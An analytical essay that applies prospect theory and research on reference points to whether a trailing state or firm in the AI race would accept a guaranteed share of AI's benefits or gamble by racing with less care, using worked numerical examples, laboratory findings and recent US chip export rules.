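# Reference points that could frame a trailing AI power's position as a loss

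## How a reference point changes a choice under risk

A reference point is the level against which someone judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. A salary of $60,000 is a gain to a person who earned $50,000 last year and a loss to a person who earned $70,000. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, starts from this observation. It predicts that people who see only losses ahead will often accept a gamble they would refuse if the same outcomes looked like gains.

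The prediction bears on AI competition because a trailing power, meaning a state or firm that knows it is behind the leader in AI capability, could measure itself against several levels. These include what it holds today, past parity (a time when it was level with the leader or believed it was), and its expected standing (the position it thought it would reach by now). It could also compare itself with a rival's trajectory, which includes the progress the rival has made and the progress forecasters expect of it. If someone promises the trailing power a share of AI's benefits or capabilities whoever wins the race, that guaranteed share may look generous compared with one of these levels and like a defeat compared with another. The trailing power could accept the share or gamble, for example by racing with less care or trying to stop the leader.

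Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier in late 2026 as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers have trailed them by an average of seven months since 2023 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. American safeguards against copying have helped delay one Chinese flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). France's Mistral also trails, and in October it scored below several Chinese open models, according to Downing (2026) in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Meta says its newest models can compete at the frontier, according to Fried (2026) in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*.

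### From final states to gains and losses

Before prospect theory, most economists described risky choice with expected utility theory, and many still do. In this theory, a person assigns a utility to each possible final state, multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. The person is cautious if each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. How the person arrived at the final state doesn't matter, so two people who each own a million dollars get the same utility from it, even if one owned two million yesterday and the other owned nothing.

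In 1979 the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky reported in *Prospect Theory* how students and university staff answered hypothetical problems about money. The sums were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month. In one problem, 95 people chose between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble was worth more on average, 3,200, but 80% took the certain sum. In another, the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. This time 92% took the gamble, although its average loss was larger. A general dislike of uncertainty cannot explain both answers, since people who simply disliked uncertainty would have taken the certain loss.

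Kahneman and Tversky named this reversal the reflection effect. They explained it by saying that people do not normally think about final states. For relatively small outcomes, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) wrote, people think of gains, losses and neutral outcomes, such as keeping what they have, rather than their total wealth. The neutral outcome is the reference point that separates choices about gains from choices about losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended the idea from gambles to ordinary consumer choice, where moving the reference point often reverses preferences even though the goods have not changed.

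Choice in this theory has two phases. In the first, framing, a person forms a picture of the options, the possible events and the outcomes, and in doing so settles on a reference point. In the second, valuation, the person weighs the options as pictured and chooses one, and all of the theory's mathematics describes this phase.

### The value function

The standard formula comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, a revision that extended the theory to gambles with any number of outcomes. Let x be an outcome minus the reference point, so that x is positive for a gain and negative for a loss. Its subjective value v(x) is then:

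v(x) = x^0.88, if x is zero or more

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88, if x is below zero

The exponent 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before. The first 10 points of loss reduce value by 17.1 units, while going from a loss of 70 to a loss of 80 reduces it by only 11.8. This makes people cautious about gains. A certain gain of 40 is worth 25.7 units and a gain of 80 is worth 47.3, which is less than twice as much, so an even chance of 80 or nothing (23.6) is worth less than the certain 40. For losses, the same flattening makes people prefer the gamble. A certain loss of 40 reduces value by 57.8 and a loss of 80 by 106.4, again less than twice as much, so an even chance of losing 80 or nothing (53.2) is less painful than the certain loss. An exponent of 1 would remove the effect and a smaller exponent would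 strengthen it, but at 0.88 the curve bends only slightly.

The multiplier 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. With these figures, a gain of 10 is worth 7.6 and a loss of 10 is worth −17.1.

Loss aversion is different from risk-taking in the face of losses, and the two mostly push choices in opposite directions. Loss aversion makes a person less willing to take a gamble that could end either above or below the reference point, because a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If every outcome is a loss, the 2.25 multiplies all of them alike, so it does not affect the choice. Diminishing sensitivity and the treatment of probabilities, described below, then tip the choice toward the gamble.

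These figures come from an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble next to a series of sure amounts, and the subject chose between the gamble and each amount. The researchers used the point at which a subject switched to work out the sure sum that the subject treated as equal to the gamble. They then fitted the formula to each person separately; 0.88 and 2.25 are the medians. Every subject received a flat $25, so no money depended on the answers, though the researchers cite other experiments in which real stakes did not change the main findings.

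Some of the problems isolated loss aversion. The typical subject would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a win of at least $202. For a possible loss of $50, the win had to be at least $101. Another pair of problems bears more directly on reference points, because it shifted the outcomes without changing the spacing between them. Subjects first compared two even-chance gambles that mixed gains and losses. When one gamble's bad outcome was $30 worse than the other's, they wanted its good outcome to be $62 better. The experimenters then added $70 to every outcome, which turned them all into gains. With no outcome below the reference point, subjects stopped giving the bad outcome extra weight and asked for only $29.

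### Probability weighting

Prospect theory also changes how probabilities enter the sum. In place of the probability p itself, a person applies a decision weight w(p), for which Tversky and Kahneman used this formula:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, each probability's weight would equal the probability itself. Lower values give small probabilities more weight than that and moderate and large ones less, so the difference between certainty and near-certainty affects a choice more than an equal difference in the middle of the scale.

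Going by the median answers, subjects treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $8, so they would have paid more than the risk's average loss of $5 to avoid it. They treated a 95% chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $84, so most would have kept the risk rather than pay $90 to remove it, even though its average loss was $95. The pattern reversed for gains. Subjects valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, more than its average gain of $5, and a 95% chance at $78, less than its average gain of $95.

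Tversky and Kahneman call the result the fourfold pattern. People are cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses, and they take risks over unlikely gains and likely losses. All 25 subjects were mostly cautious about gains and mostly risk-seeking about losses when the probability was one half or more, and 22 showed the full pattern. The common summary that losses make people gamble describes only one of the four cases, likely losses. When a loss is unlikely, the theory predicts that people will accept a smaller, certain loss to avoid it.

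Probability weighting matters even in the 1979 experiment. With the 0.88 exponent and unweighted probabilities, an 80% chance of losing 4,000 is slightly worse than a certain loss of 3,000, so the formula predicts the cautious choice, which only 8% of respondents made. Using the 1992 weight of about 0.67 for an 80% chance of loss makes the gamble the better option. Kahneman and Tversky pointed to the extra weight people give to certainty, which makes a sure gain more attractive and a sure loss harder to accept.

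Putting the pieces together, a gamble that pays a good outcome G with probability p and a bad outcome B otherwise, with a reference point r somewhere between the two, has the value

w⁺(p) × v(G − r) + w⁻(1 − p) × v(B − r)

where w⁺ uses the γ for gains and w⁻ the γ for losses. A guaranteed outcome S is worth v(S − r). The person picks whichever is larger.

### The missing rule for r

Everything in that formula has an estimate except r. The theory does not specify which reference point people adopt. Its founders, Tversky and Kahneman, noted in 1992 that no formal theory of framing was available. In 1991 they had written that the reference point usually matches a person's current position but that "aspirations, expectations, norms, and social comparisons" can influence it too. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2020) quotes that sentence and traces the difficulty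 back to 1952, when the economist Harry Markowitz built a similar analysis around what he called customary wealth. He wanted a way to calculate customary wealth when it differed from present wealth, but wrote that "I do not have such a rule and formula."

Baillon and colleagues object that this gap gives the analyst so much freedom in deriving predictions that a rigorous test becomes impossible. An analyst can always explain a government's risk-taking by finding some level that the government was below, and explain its caution by saying that it must have been comparing itself with something lower. This freedom is especially wide for a trailing power, because its current position, its declared ambitions and a more successful neighbour are all easy to see, and each belongs to a category on the 1991 list.

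### A guaranteed 40 or a gamble on 80

An example shows how much the choice can depend on the reference point r. Suppose a power's share of AI capability is measured from 0 to 100, and the power holds 10 today. It can accept a guaranteed share of 40 or take a gamble with a 48% chance of 80 and a 52% chance of 0. The gamble's average is 38.4, a little below 40, so a power that cared only about averages would accept the guaranteed share.

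The table compares four reference points. The first is 10, today's holding. The second is 40, the offer, assuming the power already regards it as its own. The offer is also the power's security level, the best outcome it can be sure of. The third is 50, past parity between two equals. The fourth is 80, which could be the power's expected standing or the level a rival is about to reach. The table uses the value function with unweighted probabilities, and its last column gives the chance of winning at which the offer and the gamble would be equally good.

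| Reference point | Value of the guaranteed 40 | Value of the gamble | Better option | Chance of winning that would make them equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (today) | 19.9 | 11.3 | Offer | 63% |
| 40 (the offer itself) | 0 | −17.7 | Offer | 69% |
| 50 (past parity) | −17.1 | −27.0 | Offer | 59% |
| 80 (expected standing, or the rival's level) | −57.8 | −55.3 | Gamble | 46% |

With a reference point of 10, the offer is a gain of 30, worth 19.9. The gamble is a 48% chance of gaining 70 (worth 42.0) and a 52% chance of losing the 10 that the power has (worth -17.1). Weighted by probability, the gamble is worth 11.3, well below the offer.

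In the row for 50, a power that measures itself against past parity accepts the offer, even though it sees the offer as a loss of 10 and might be expected to gamble. The gamble can end in a gain of 30 or a loss of 50. The gain has a value of 19.9 and the loss a value of −70.4, because loss aversion applies only to the loss. Weighted by their chances, these values add up to −27.0, well below the −17.1 for the certain loss of 10.

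With a reference point of 80, the power is instead in the loss domain, where every realistic outcome lies at or below the reference point. Taking the offer means a loss of 40. Winning the gamble would only bring the power up to the reference point, which has a value of zero, and losing it would mean a loss of 80. A loss of 80 hurts less than twice as much as a loss of 40, so a 52% chance of the larger loss is slightly better than the certainty of the smaller one.

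A reference point above the offer is therefore not enough to make the power gamble. If r rises from 40 and everything else stays the same, the offer remains the better option until r reaches about 72, close to the gamble's best result of 80. The power must be so dissatisfied that even a win would do little more than restore what it regards as normal. This condition is much narrower than the one in the popular version of the theory, where a sense of loss is enough.

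Loss aversion accounts for most of the distance between 40 and 72. If gains and losses counted equally, with the multiplier at 1 and the exponent still at 0.88, the choice would flip at about 43.5, just above the offer, and a power that compared itself with past parity would gamble. With the multiplier at 2.25 and the exponent at 1, no reference point would make this gamble the better option. Diminishing sensitivity makes the gamble more attractive, while loss aversion makes it less attractive as long as the gamble has an outcome above the reference point.

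The last column of the table shows that the power is most cautious when it takes the offer as its reference point. It would then need a 69% chance of winning to choose the gamble, against 63% when it compares the offer with today's 10. Raising the reference point from 10 to 40 therefore makes the power more cautious, and only further increases make it bolder. The gamble's advantage is greatest at a reference point of exactly 80 and then shrinks. At 100 the two options are nearly equal, at −82.6 and −82.4, because the curve is almost straight far below the reference point.

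Older experimental evidence shows the same contrast. Kahneman and Tversky cite data from Williams, whose subjects were indifferent between getting nothing and taking a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. They wanted good odds before accepting a bet that could leave them above or below their starting position. The same subjects were indifferent between a certain loss of 100 and an 80% chance of losing 200, even though that gamble loses 160 on average. The two cases differed in whether the gamble could end in a gain.

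How good the gamble is matters as much as the frame. The 48% chance of winning in the example lies in a narrow band. A power that cared only about averages would need 50%, and a power with its reference point at 80 would need just under 46%. If the chance falls to 45%, no reference point makes the gamble the better option. If it rises to 50%, so that the gamble and the offer have the same average, the choice flips at a reference point of about 67 instead of 72. So with plain probabilities, the loss frame can make a slightly unfavourable gamble acceptable, but it cannot do the same for a bad one. At 46%, the power gives up about 3.5 points of expected share for a chance of restoration, which is a small distortion by the standards of real policy.

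Probability weighting makes the distortion larger. With the 1992 estimates, the 48% chance of winning gets a weight of about 0.41 when winning is a gain, and the 52% chance of losing gets about 0.47. The reference point determines which of these reductions matters more. At 10, most of the gamble's value lies in the win, so weighting lowers its value from 11.3 to 9.3. At the higher reference points the large loss dominates, so reducing its weight raises the gamble's value, from −17.7 to −16.4 at 40, from −27.0 to −24.6 at 50 and from −55.3 to −49.6 at 80. The better option stays the same in all four rows, but the switch to the gamble now comes at a lower reference point, about 62.5. The cautious option is still better at past parity, which is 50.

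The effect is substantial for losses. Tversky and Kahneman give a case with the same proportions as the last row of the table. They estimate that a certain loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200. By the same proportions, a power with its reference point at 80 would give up a guaranteed 40 for any chance above 36% of winning 80, even though a 36% chance yields only about 29 on average. Their matching estimate for gains implies that a power with its reference point at 0 would want a 71% chance of winning 80 before it gave up the same 40. In the most extreme case, then, the choice of reference point changes the required chance of winning by about 35 percentage points.

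All of these figures are illustrative. They apply the median answers of 25 graduate students, about sums of a few hundred dollars at most, to governments and companies deciding about something that has no agreed unit. Half the AI capability may be worth much more or much less than half the value. Tversky and Kahneman themselves called estimating such a model problematic and trusted the general shape of the curves more than the exact numbers. Individual answers were also noisy. When subjects met the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation between their two valuations averaged only 0.55. The flip at 72 or 62.5 deserves no more confidence than these estimates. The ordering, in which the offer wins from the low and middle reference points and the gamble becomes more attractive near the top, is more reliable because it needs only a bend in the curve and a multiplier well above 1.

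The probabilities are perhaps the weakest part of the comparison. The students knew their odds exactly, but nobody can say that a race for AI capability offers a 48% chance of success. The weighting formula fits reasonably well between 5% and 95%. Outside that range, Tversky and Kahneman found that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether, so the formula is a poor guide to how a power would treat a remote chance of catastrophe. They also report that willingness to bet depends on the source of the uncertainty. People often prefer betting on a subject they feel competent in, where the odds are vague, to entering a lottery with matching odds. A government with great faith in its own engineers may therefore find a 48% chance more attractive than the students did.

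## Comparing with what the power holds today

The status quo, meaning what the power holds today, is the strongest candidate for the default reference point. Tversky and Kahneman considered it the usual one, and most subjects in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues used either the status quo or the security level. It is also the easiest level to observe. An outsider can count a country's chips and test its models before the country makes a choice, but often has to guess its hopes from the choice itself.

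If a trailing power compares outcomes with what it holds today, being behind is not a loss, however far ahead the leader is. Any guaranteed share above its present holding is a gain, so the theory mostly predicts caution.

### The pull of what people already have

People tend to value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Levy reported in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997) that owners typically ask about twice as much for a thing as buyers will pay. Loss aversion would explain this gap, because the seller loses the thing and the buyer gains it. The gap persisted in experiments where people traded repeatedly and saw the results of each round. It is large for mugs and wetlands but small for lottery tickets, so it may also be small for a position in an unfinished AI race, which is partly a bet on an uncertain prize.

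Status quo bias is the related tendency to stick with an existing arrangement more often than its merits justify. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested it on 486 students in Boston and at Harvard, who answered hypothetical questions in class without payment. In one question, they chose among up to four investments for an inheritance from a great-uncle. Some read that they had inherited money, while others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. From six questions of this kind, the researchers estimated that an option chosen by 50% of people from a neutral list would attract about 59% as the status quo. Unpopular options gained the most, with one chosen by 9% from a neutral list attracting an estimated 25% as the status quo.

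Another question measured the bias in rent. Students who imagined running a firm in an older building valued a move to a newer, better-located one at about 10% of the rent. Students who imagined starting in the newer building wanted about 22% off the rent to move to the older one, again a ratio of roughly two to one. But the status quo only partly determined how students divided scarce water between a town and its farmers. Some read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, and others read that he had given it 300,000. The town's average allocation was 153,000 acre-feet in the first group and only 200,000 in the second.

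Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans online. They found strong support for the bias in three and little in the fourth, about the colour of a car. They also describe a car insurance case that involved real money. Drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for a lower premium, and 75% kept the full right. Drivers in New Jersey started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, and only 20% did. A trailing power could be similarly reluctant to accept an agreement to share AI's benefits if it had to give up something it already has, such as an independent research programme.

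Not all of this is evidence about reference points. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) connected status quo bias with loss aversion, but Xiao and colleagues list other plausible causes. People may fear regretting a change more than regretting inaction, or reasonably assume that what has worked will keep working. A government could prefer its present position for either reason without feeling that a change would be a loss.

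Levy applies the idea to foreign policy, as Robert Jervis had done in 1992. He expects leaders to take more risks to keep their country's international position than to improve it, and states to cooperate more easily when dividing gains than when dividing losses. He presents these as hypotheses, and they have less evidence behind them than the laboratory findings do. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* has the best large sample, 100 disputes that the United States started under Section 301, its law against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. American policy makers were more resolute when trying to prevent a loss than when seeking a gain. That fits the hypothesis about risk, though holding out in a trade dispute is not the same as accepting a gamble, and the United States was seldom the weaker party.

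### A share of a much larger total

Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, makes the most ambitious argument from this starting point in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He begins with two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, so one's gain is the other's loss. He then assumes log utility, which means that every doubling of resources is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million.

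Drexler next considers a total that grows. If it grows by half, both actors can gain, but each still has a strong reason to grab most of it. If advanced AI multiplies the total by a thousand, he argues, the difference between getting 50% and getting 90% is relatively small. Securing a substantial share then matters more than enlarging it, especially since trying to take nearly everything risks a conflict that could destroy the gains.

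The table applies his assumptions to an actor that starts with half of the original total. Gains are in natural-log units, so a doubling is worth 0.69.

| Growth of the total | Gain from getting 50% | Gain from getting 90% | First gain as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 1.28 | 54% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 92% |

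With thousandfold growth, half of the total gives the actor 92% of the improvement it could get by taking nine-tenths. A trailing power that started with only a tenth of the original total would get 94%. The argument therefore works at least as well for the weaker side, provided that side is offered at least half.

The gap between the two gains, however, is 0.59 in every row. Log utility on its own gives an actor as much reason to want 90% instead of 50% after thousandfold growth as before it. The gap shrinks only relative to the whole improvement, which has to be measured from a starting point. Drexler specifies one by describing the difference "as seen from the initial position", and he defends this condition in a footnote. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year for personal consumption. Log utility treats the difference between $100,000 and $200,000 as equal to the difference between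 $100 million and $200 million, but Drexler thinks most people in that position would care far more about the first. He concludes that the perceived value of an outcome depends on the situation from which a person views it. In prospect theory's terms, his claim requires the status quo to be the reference point.

For an actor that simply maximises expected log utility, abundance discourages fighting only if the loser can miss out on it. Suppose the actor can accept half of the enlarged total or fight for 90%. If losing would leave it with only its original holding, it needs a 92% chance of winning for the fight to be worthwhile. If the loser instead gets the remaining 10% of the enlarged total, the required chance is 73%, the same as with no growth at all.

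Prospect theory supports the first half of Drexler's argument better than the second. Measured from the status quo, both shares are gains. But the value function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated is much straighter than a logarithm, and on their curve half of the thousandfold total is worth only about 60% as much as nine-tenths of it. The figure is only illustrative, but it shows that treating the share as a gain does not by itself make the rest of the total unimportant.

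Drexler adds that the decision must in effect be a single step. Ten doublings also multiply a total by about a thousand, but an actor that updates its reference point after each doubling faces the third row of the table ten times. Each time, half of the total offers only 54% of what the actor could get by grabbing. AI competition looks more like this series, because developers release new models every few months and governments revise their policies between releases. A binding agreement about the final division, signed before most of the growth, would come closer to a single step.

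### Losing access to chips

A power that compares its position with what it holds today can still feel a loss if someone takes part of that away. For example, US export controls kept Chinese AI companies from freely importing the most advanced Nvidia chips, but the companies could use them remotely in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this remote use, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

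The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American action against methods that Chinese developers "have long relied on". Moonshot AI, one of these developers, usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval to reach a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. On the status quo view, that slower pace would be a loss for Moonshot, but its position behind the American leaders before the rule was not.

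This kind of loss also comes closer to the narrow condition under which prospect theory predicts that people will gamble. Suppose a company in Moonshot's position can either accept slower releases or try a risky way of replacing the computing power it lost. Success would mostly restore the old pace, so the gamble offers little or nothing above the reference point. A company that was behind but still had everything it had yesterday would have more to lose by gambling.

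Chinese officials described the rule as a departure from an agreed position. The foreign ministry said it went against understandings between the two countries and harmed the legitimate interests of Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry cited a consensus between the two heads of state. The essay *Before parity*, from the spring of 2026, had predicted this reaction, arguing that China would see stricter chip controls as a violation of the status quo that began with the Busan summit in October 2025.

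These statements are only moderate evidence about how Chinese leaders see their position. Calling a new restriction a breach of an agreement helps a government in negotiation, whatever it privately compares itself with. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for consultation, so its response was not much of a gamble. *Before parity* itself claims that China's incentive for sabotage grows the further behind China thinks it is. This fits the status quo view badly, because the distance from the leader would then matter even if nobody had taken anything away from China.

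The two governments may also disagree about what the Chinese companies held. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote access as contestable. Washington could see access that a Chinese company regards as its own as a loophole that should never have existed.

### A status quo that is risky or moving

Levy argues that prospect theory is difficult to apply to foreign policy in general, because laboratory subjects usually choose between a sure thing and a gamble, while political leaders usually choose between two risky options. Doing nothing carries risks, and so does a negotiated agreement. A trailing power that accepts a guaranteed share has to trust the leading power to keep its promise even after growing much stronger.

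A reference point doesn't have to be a safe option, though, or an option at all. A power can compare two gambles with what it holds today, as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did in some of their problems. So the status quo can still be a reference point despite Levy's objection. The objection is a bigger problem for the prediction that the power will be cautious, because an analyst who can't tell whether racing or relying on a promise is riskier can't say which one a cautious power would choose.

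The status quo can also be hard to identify after a sudden change. Levy's example is Saddam Hussein, whose refusal to leave Kuwait after invading it in 1990 fits two accounts. He may have come to see Kuwait as his, so that withdrawal would have been a loss. Or he may still have compared himself with his position before the invasion, found that position intolerable and judged the risk of war acceptable. But Levy cites experimental evidence that people adjust to gains almost at once and to losses slowly, which suggests that Chinese developers would keep comparing their access with what they had before November 19.

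A race makes the problem worse, because a power that keeps exactly what it has falls further behind as others advance. Defenders of the status quo view can reply that what a power has today includes its relative position. Taliaferro (2004), in *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk*, argues that great powers start risky interventions in distant regions because their leaders are averse to losing relative power, status or prestige. For Chinese AI developers, the reference point would be their average lag of about seven months. Staying seven months behind would be neutral, and falling a year behind would be a loss. This standard is less demanding than matching the leader, because the power only has to stay as close as it is now to avoid a loss.

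The reply preserves the status quo as a reference point in a race, but it undermines much of Drexler's argument. Suppose a power's share falls from a tenth of today's total to a hundredth of a total a thousand times larger. It would have a hundred times the resources it holds today but would have lost nine-tenths of its share. Drexler accepts that concern for relative status can limit cooperation and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He answers that defence could become strong enough for unequal powers to live safely side by side, so that a smaller share would not endanger a country. He says this needs further investigation. A trailing power that doubted it would have good reason to count its share of the total as part of what it holds today.

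## Comparing with parity that has been lost

A power that counts its share of the total among its possessions loses something whenever that share shrinks. How long the loss matters depends on adaptation, which is how a reference point moves toward a new situation after a gain or a loss. If adaptation were immediate, a power that had slipped from first place to third would compare everything with third place. Levy describes adaptation as quick after gains and slow after losses. Past parity could therefore serve as the reference point, because a power that had lost it would still judge its situation by the better position it used to have.

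*Reference Point Adaptation* (Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2007) shows why the speed of adaptation matters with the example of an investor who buys a share at $30 and sees it fall to $20. She expects it to either rise or fall by $5 next, with equal chances. If she still compares the price with $30, both outcomes are losses, and diminishing sensitivity makes keeping the share slightly more attractive than selling it. If her reference point has moved to $20, one outcome is a gain and the other is a loss of the same size, so loss aversion leads her to sell.

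### How far a reference point moves

Arkes and colleagues asked 138 finance students at Ohio State University to imagine that they had bought a share at $30 and that it had risen to $36 a month later. The students named the price today that would make them just as happy as that news had, and their average answer was $40.24. If happiness depends only on the distance from the reference point, the reference point must have moved up by the extra $4.24, or about 71% of the gain. Another 141 students imagined the share falling to $24 and named the price that would make them just as sad. Their average answer of $21.49 implies that the reference point moved down by only $2.51, or about 42% of an equal loss.

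The researchers then ran a trading game with real money. Each of 100 students held shares bought at $20. The price had since moved to $26 or $14, and a coin toss would then move it $4 up or down. Before the toss, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell, under rules that made an honest answer the best strategy. The researchers used the value function to infer the reference point from that price. For some shares, the students first had to sell at the new price and buy back at the same price, which was intended to make them treat the earlier gain or loss as settled.

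In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2008), the same team repeated both methods with students in China, South Korea and the United States. The Chinese and Korean answers did not differ significantly, so the team pooled them. The table shows how far the reference point moved, on average, after a change of $6 or the equivalent in local prices.

| Students and method | After a gain | After a loss | After a gain, with forced sale | After a loss, with forced sale |
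|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, questionnaire | 4.24 | 2.51 | 5.84 | 3.07 |
| Ohio and Chicago, trading | 5.75 | 5.13 | 6.10 | 5.55 |
| American, later questionnaire | 3.63 | 2.56 | – | – |
| Chinese and Korean, questionnaire | 6.15 | 4.21 | – | – |
| American, later trading | 6.62 | 4.92 | 6.77 | 5.06 |
| Chinese and Korean, trading | 6.65 | 5.54 | 6.41 | 5.10 |

The reference point moved further after a gain than after a loss in every comparison. But adaptation to losses was slow only relative to gains. In the trading games, students had already absorbed more than 80% of a loss by the time they named a price, so the finding does not mean that people don't get over losses.

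The sizes in the trading rows are uncertain because they depend on the assumed curve. When the team used the exponents estimated from its own subjects (0.84 for Americans and 0.97 for Asians), only 20–30% of the answers yielded a reference point. It used 0.5 instead, and the earlier study had used 0.2. The direction is more reliable, because gains produced more adaptation than losses under every combination of values the team tried.

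The cross-cultural results also give little support to the idea that Chinese decision makers would be unusually attached to a lost position. In the questionnaire, the Asian students absorbed 70% of a loss and the Americans 43%. The Asian students were also less loss averse, with a multiplier of 1.55 for a $25 loss, compared with 1.89 for the Americans. In the earlier example of a guaranteed 40 or a gamble on 80, a multiplier of 1.55 lowers the reference point at which the gamble becomes the better option from about 72 to about 66, still well above past parity at 50. These results come from business students trading imaginary shares, so they are weak evidence about a government.

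Arkes and colleagues explain the asymmetry by which reference point feels best. After a gain, raising the reference point lets a person enjoy the next gain more. After a loss, leaving it in place makes a further loss hurt less, because the value curve is flatter farther from the reference point. This reasoning implies that people would never adapt to losses, so the researchers add that a sense of reality partly lowers the reference point.

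### Where the history began

A power's history has more than two points. Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, showed 55 students in Mannheim 63 price histories for a share. The students imagined having bought at the first price and being unable to trade since. They then clicked on the selling price that would leave them neither happy nor unhappy, which served as their reference point. The study included pairs of histories that differed in only one respect. In one pair, the current, highest, lowest and average prices matched, but one share had cost €250 and the other €150. The average reference points were €235 and €182, so a €100 difference in purchase price moved the reference point by about €53.

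Across all the histories, the first price had about half the weight in the reference point, the current price had about 30%, and the prices in between shared the rest. The highest price had almost no influence of its own. A share that went from €200 to €250 and back to €200 produced a reference point only €6 higher than one that had stayed at €200. In an earlier experiment by Uri Gneezy, people were most willing to sell when a price matched its past peak, which suggested that the peak does matter, but Baucells and colleagues object that he did not test the peak against rival explanations.

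The published version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (2011), adds that the weights on intermediate prices do not fade with age. People therefore seem to look back over the whole price history rather than adjust yesterday's reference point a little each day, and the starting price keeps much of its influence. This finding supports past parity as a reference point better than the gap between gains and losses does, but only for a power whose history began at parity.

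The students' reference points also varied a great deal. Sixteen relied almost entirely on the purchase price, eight used the current price, and most of the others combined both with an average of the prices in between. Two leaders with the same history could easily disagree about whether their country was in the loss domain.

### Breaking even

A reference point that stays high changes which gambles look attractive. Thaler and Johnson, in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), ran experiments with real money and found a "break-even effect", in which people who had already lost were especially drawn to options that offered a chance to get back to where they started. A loss alone did not have this effect. Arkes and colleagues recount that the subjects were less willing to gamble after a loss than when the experimenters included the same loss in the outcomes on offer.

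The distinction fits the narrow condition for gambling in the earlier example. On this evidence, a trailing power that still measured itself against parity would be more tempted by a project that might fully restore parity than by one that would probably close half the gap.

### Paper losses and realised losses

Studies had long disagreed about whether people take more or less risk after a loss. In *The Realization Effect*, Imas (2016) traced the disagreement to whether the loss was final. People avoided risk after a realised loss but took more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they still owned. He defined realisation as the transfer of money, or something else of value, between accounts.

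In *Closing a mental account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) repeated Imas's main experiment with 203 people. Each could bet up to €2 on each of four throws of a die, with a one-in-six chance of winning seven times the stake. After the third throw, the experimenters either settled participants' earnings or left them on paper. Among people who were losing, those with paper losses bet 16 cents more on the last throw than those with realised losses. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 38 cents in Imas's experiment. People became more cautious after a realised loss, but the researchers could not confirm that a paper loss made them bolder.

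In another version of the experiment, with 304 people and different odds, the effect disappeared when the gamble was symmetric or offered a likely small win and an unlikely large loss. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, likewise found little difference between paper and realised outcomes when the rare outcome was the bad one. People seem to chase losses only when a gamble offers a small chance of a large win.

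The gambles open to a trailing power differ in this respect. If a company stakes its remaining computing power on an untested method that will probably fail but might let it overtake the leader, the gamble resembles the throw of the die. Cutting back on safety testing to save two months is closer to the opposite case, with a likely small gain and a small chance of disaster. The experiments give some reason to expect a power with a paper loss to try the untested method, but almost no reason to expect it to cut back on safety testing.

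Under Imas's definition, a state or firm that falls in the AI rankings has not yet realised a loss, because nothing has changed hands and the next model could reverse the fall. A firm realises the loss when it sells its AI laboratory, or closes it and pays to use a rival's model. States have fewer occasions to realise a loss. Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 was arguably one for Britain, and a treaty that fixed a country's share of computing power below its rival's could be another. Most trailing powers therefore have only paper losses, and their leaders can describe the lag as temporary for as long as they keep competing.

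The forced sales in the table offer mixed support for the idea that a formal settlement would help a trailing power let go of parity. Selling and buying back moved the Americans' reference points further toward the new price, as the researchers had expected, but it had the opposite effect on the Chinese and Korean students. After a loss, their average adaptation fell from 5.54 to 5.10.

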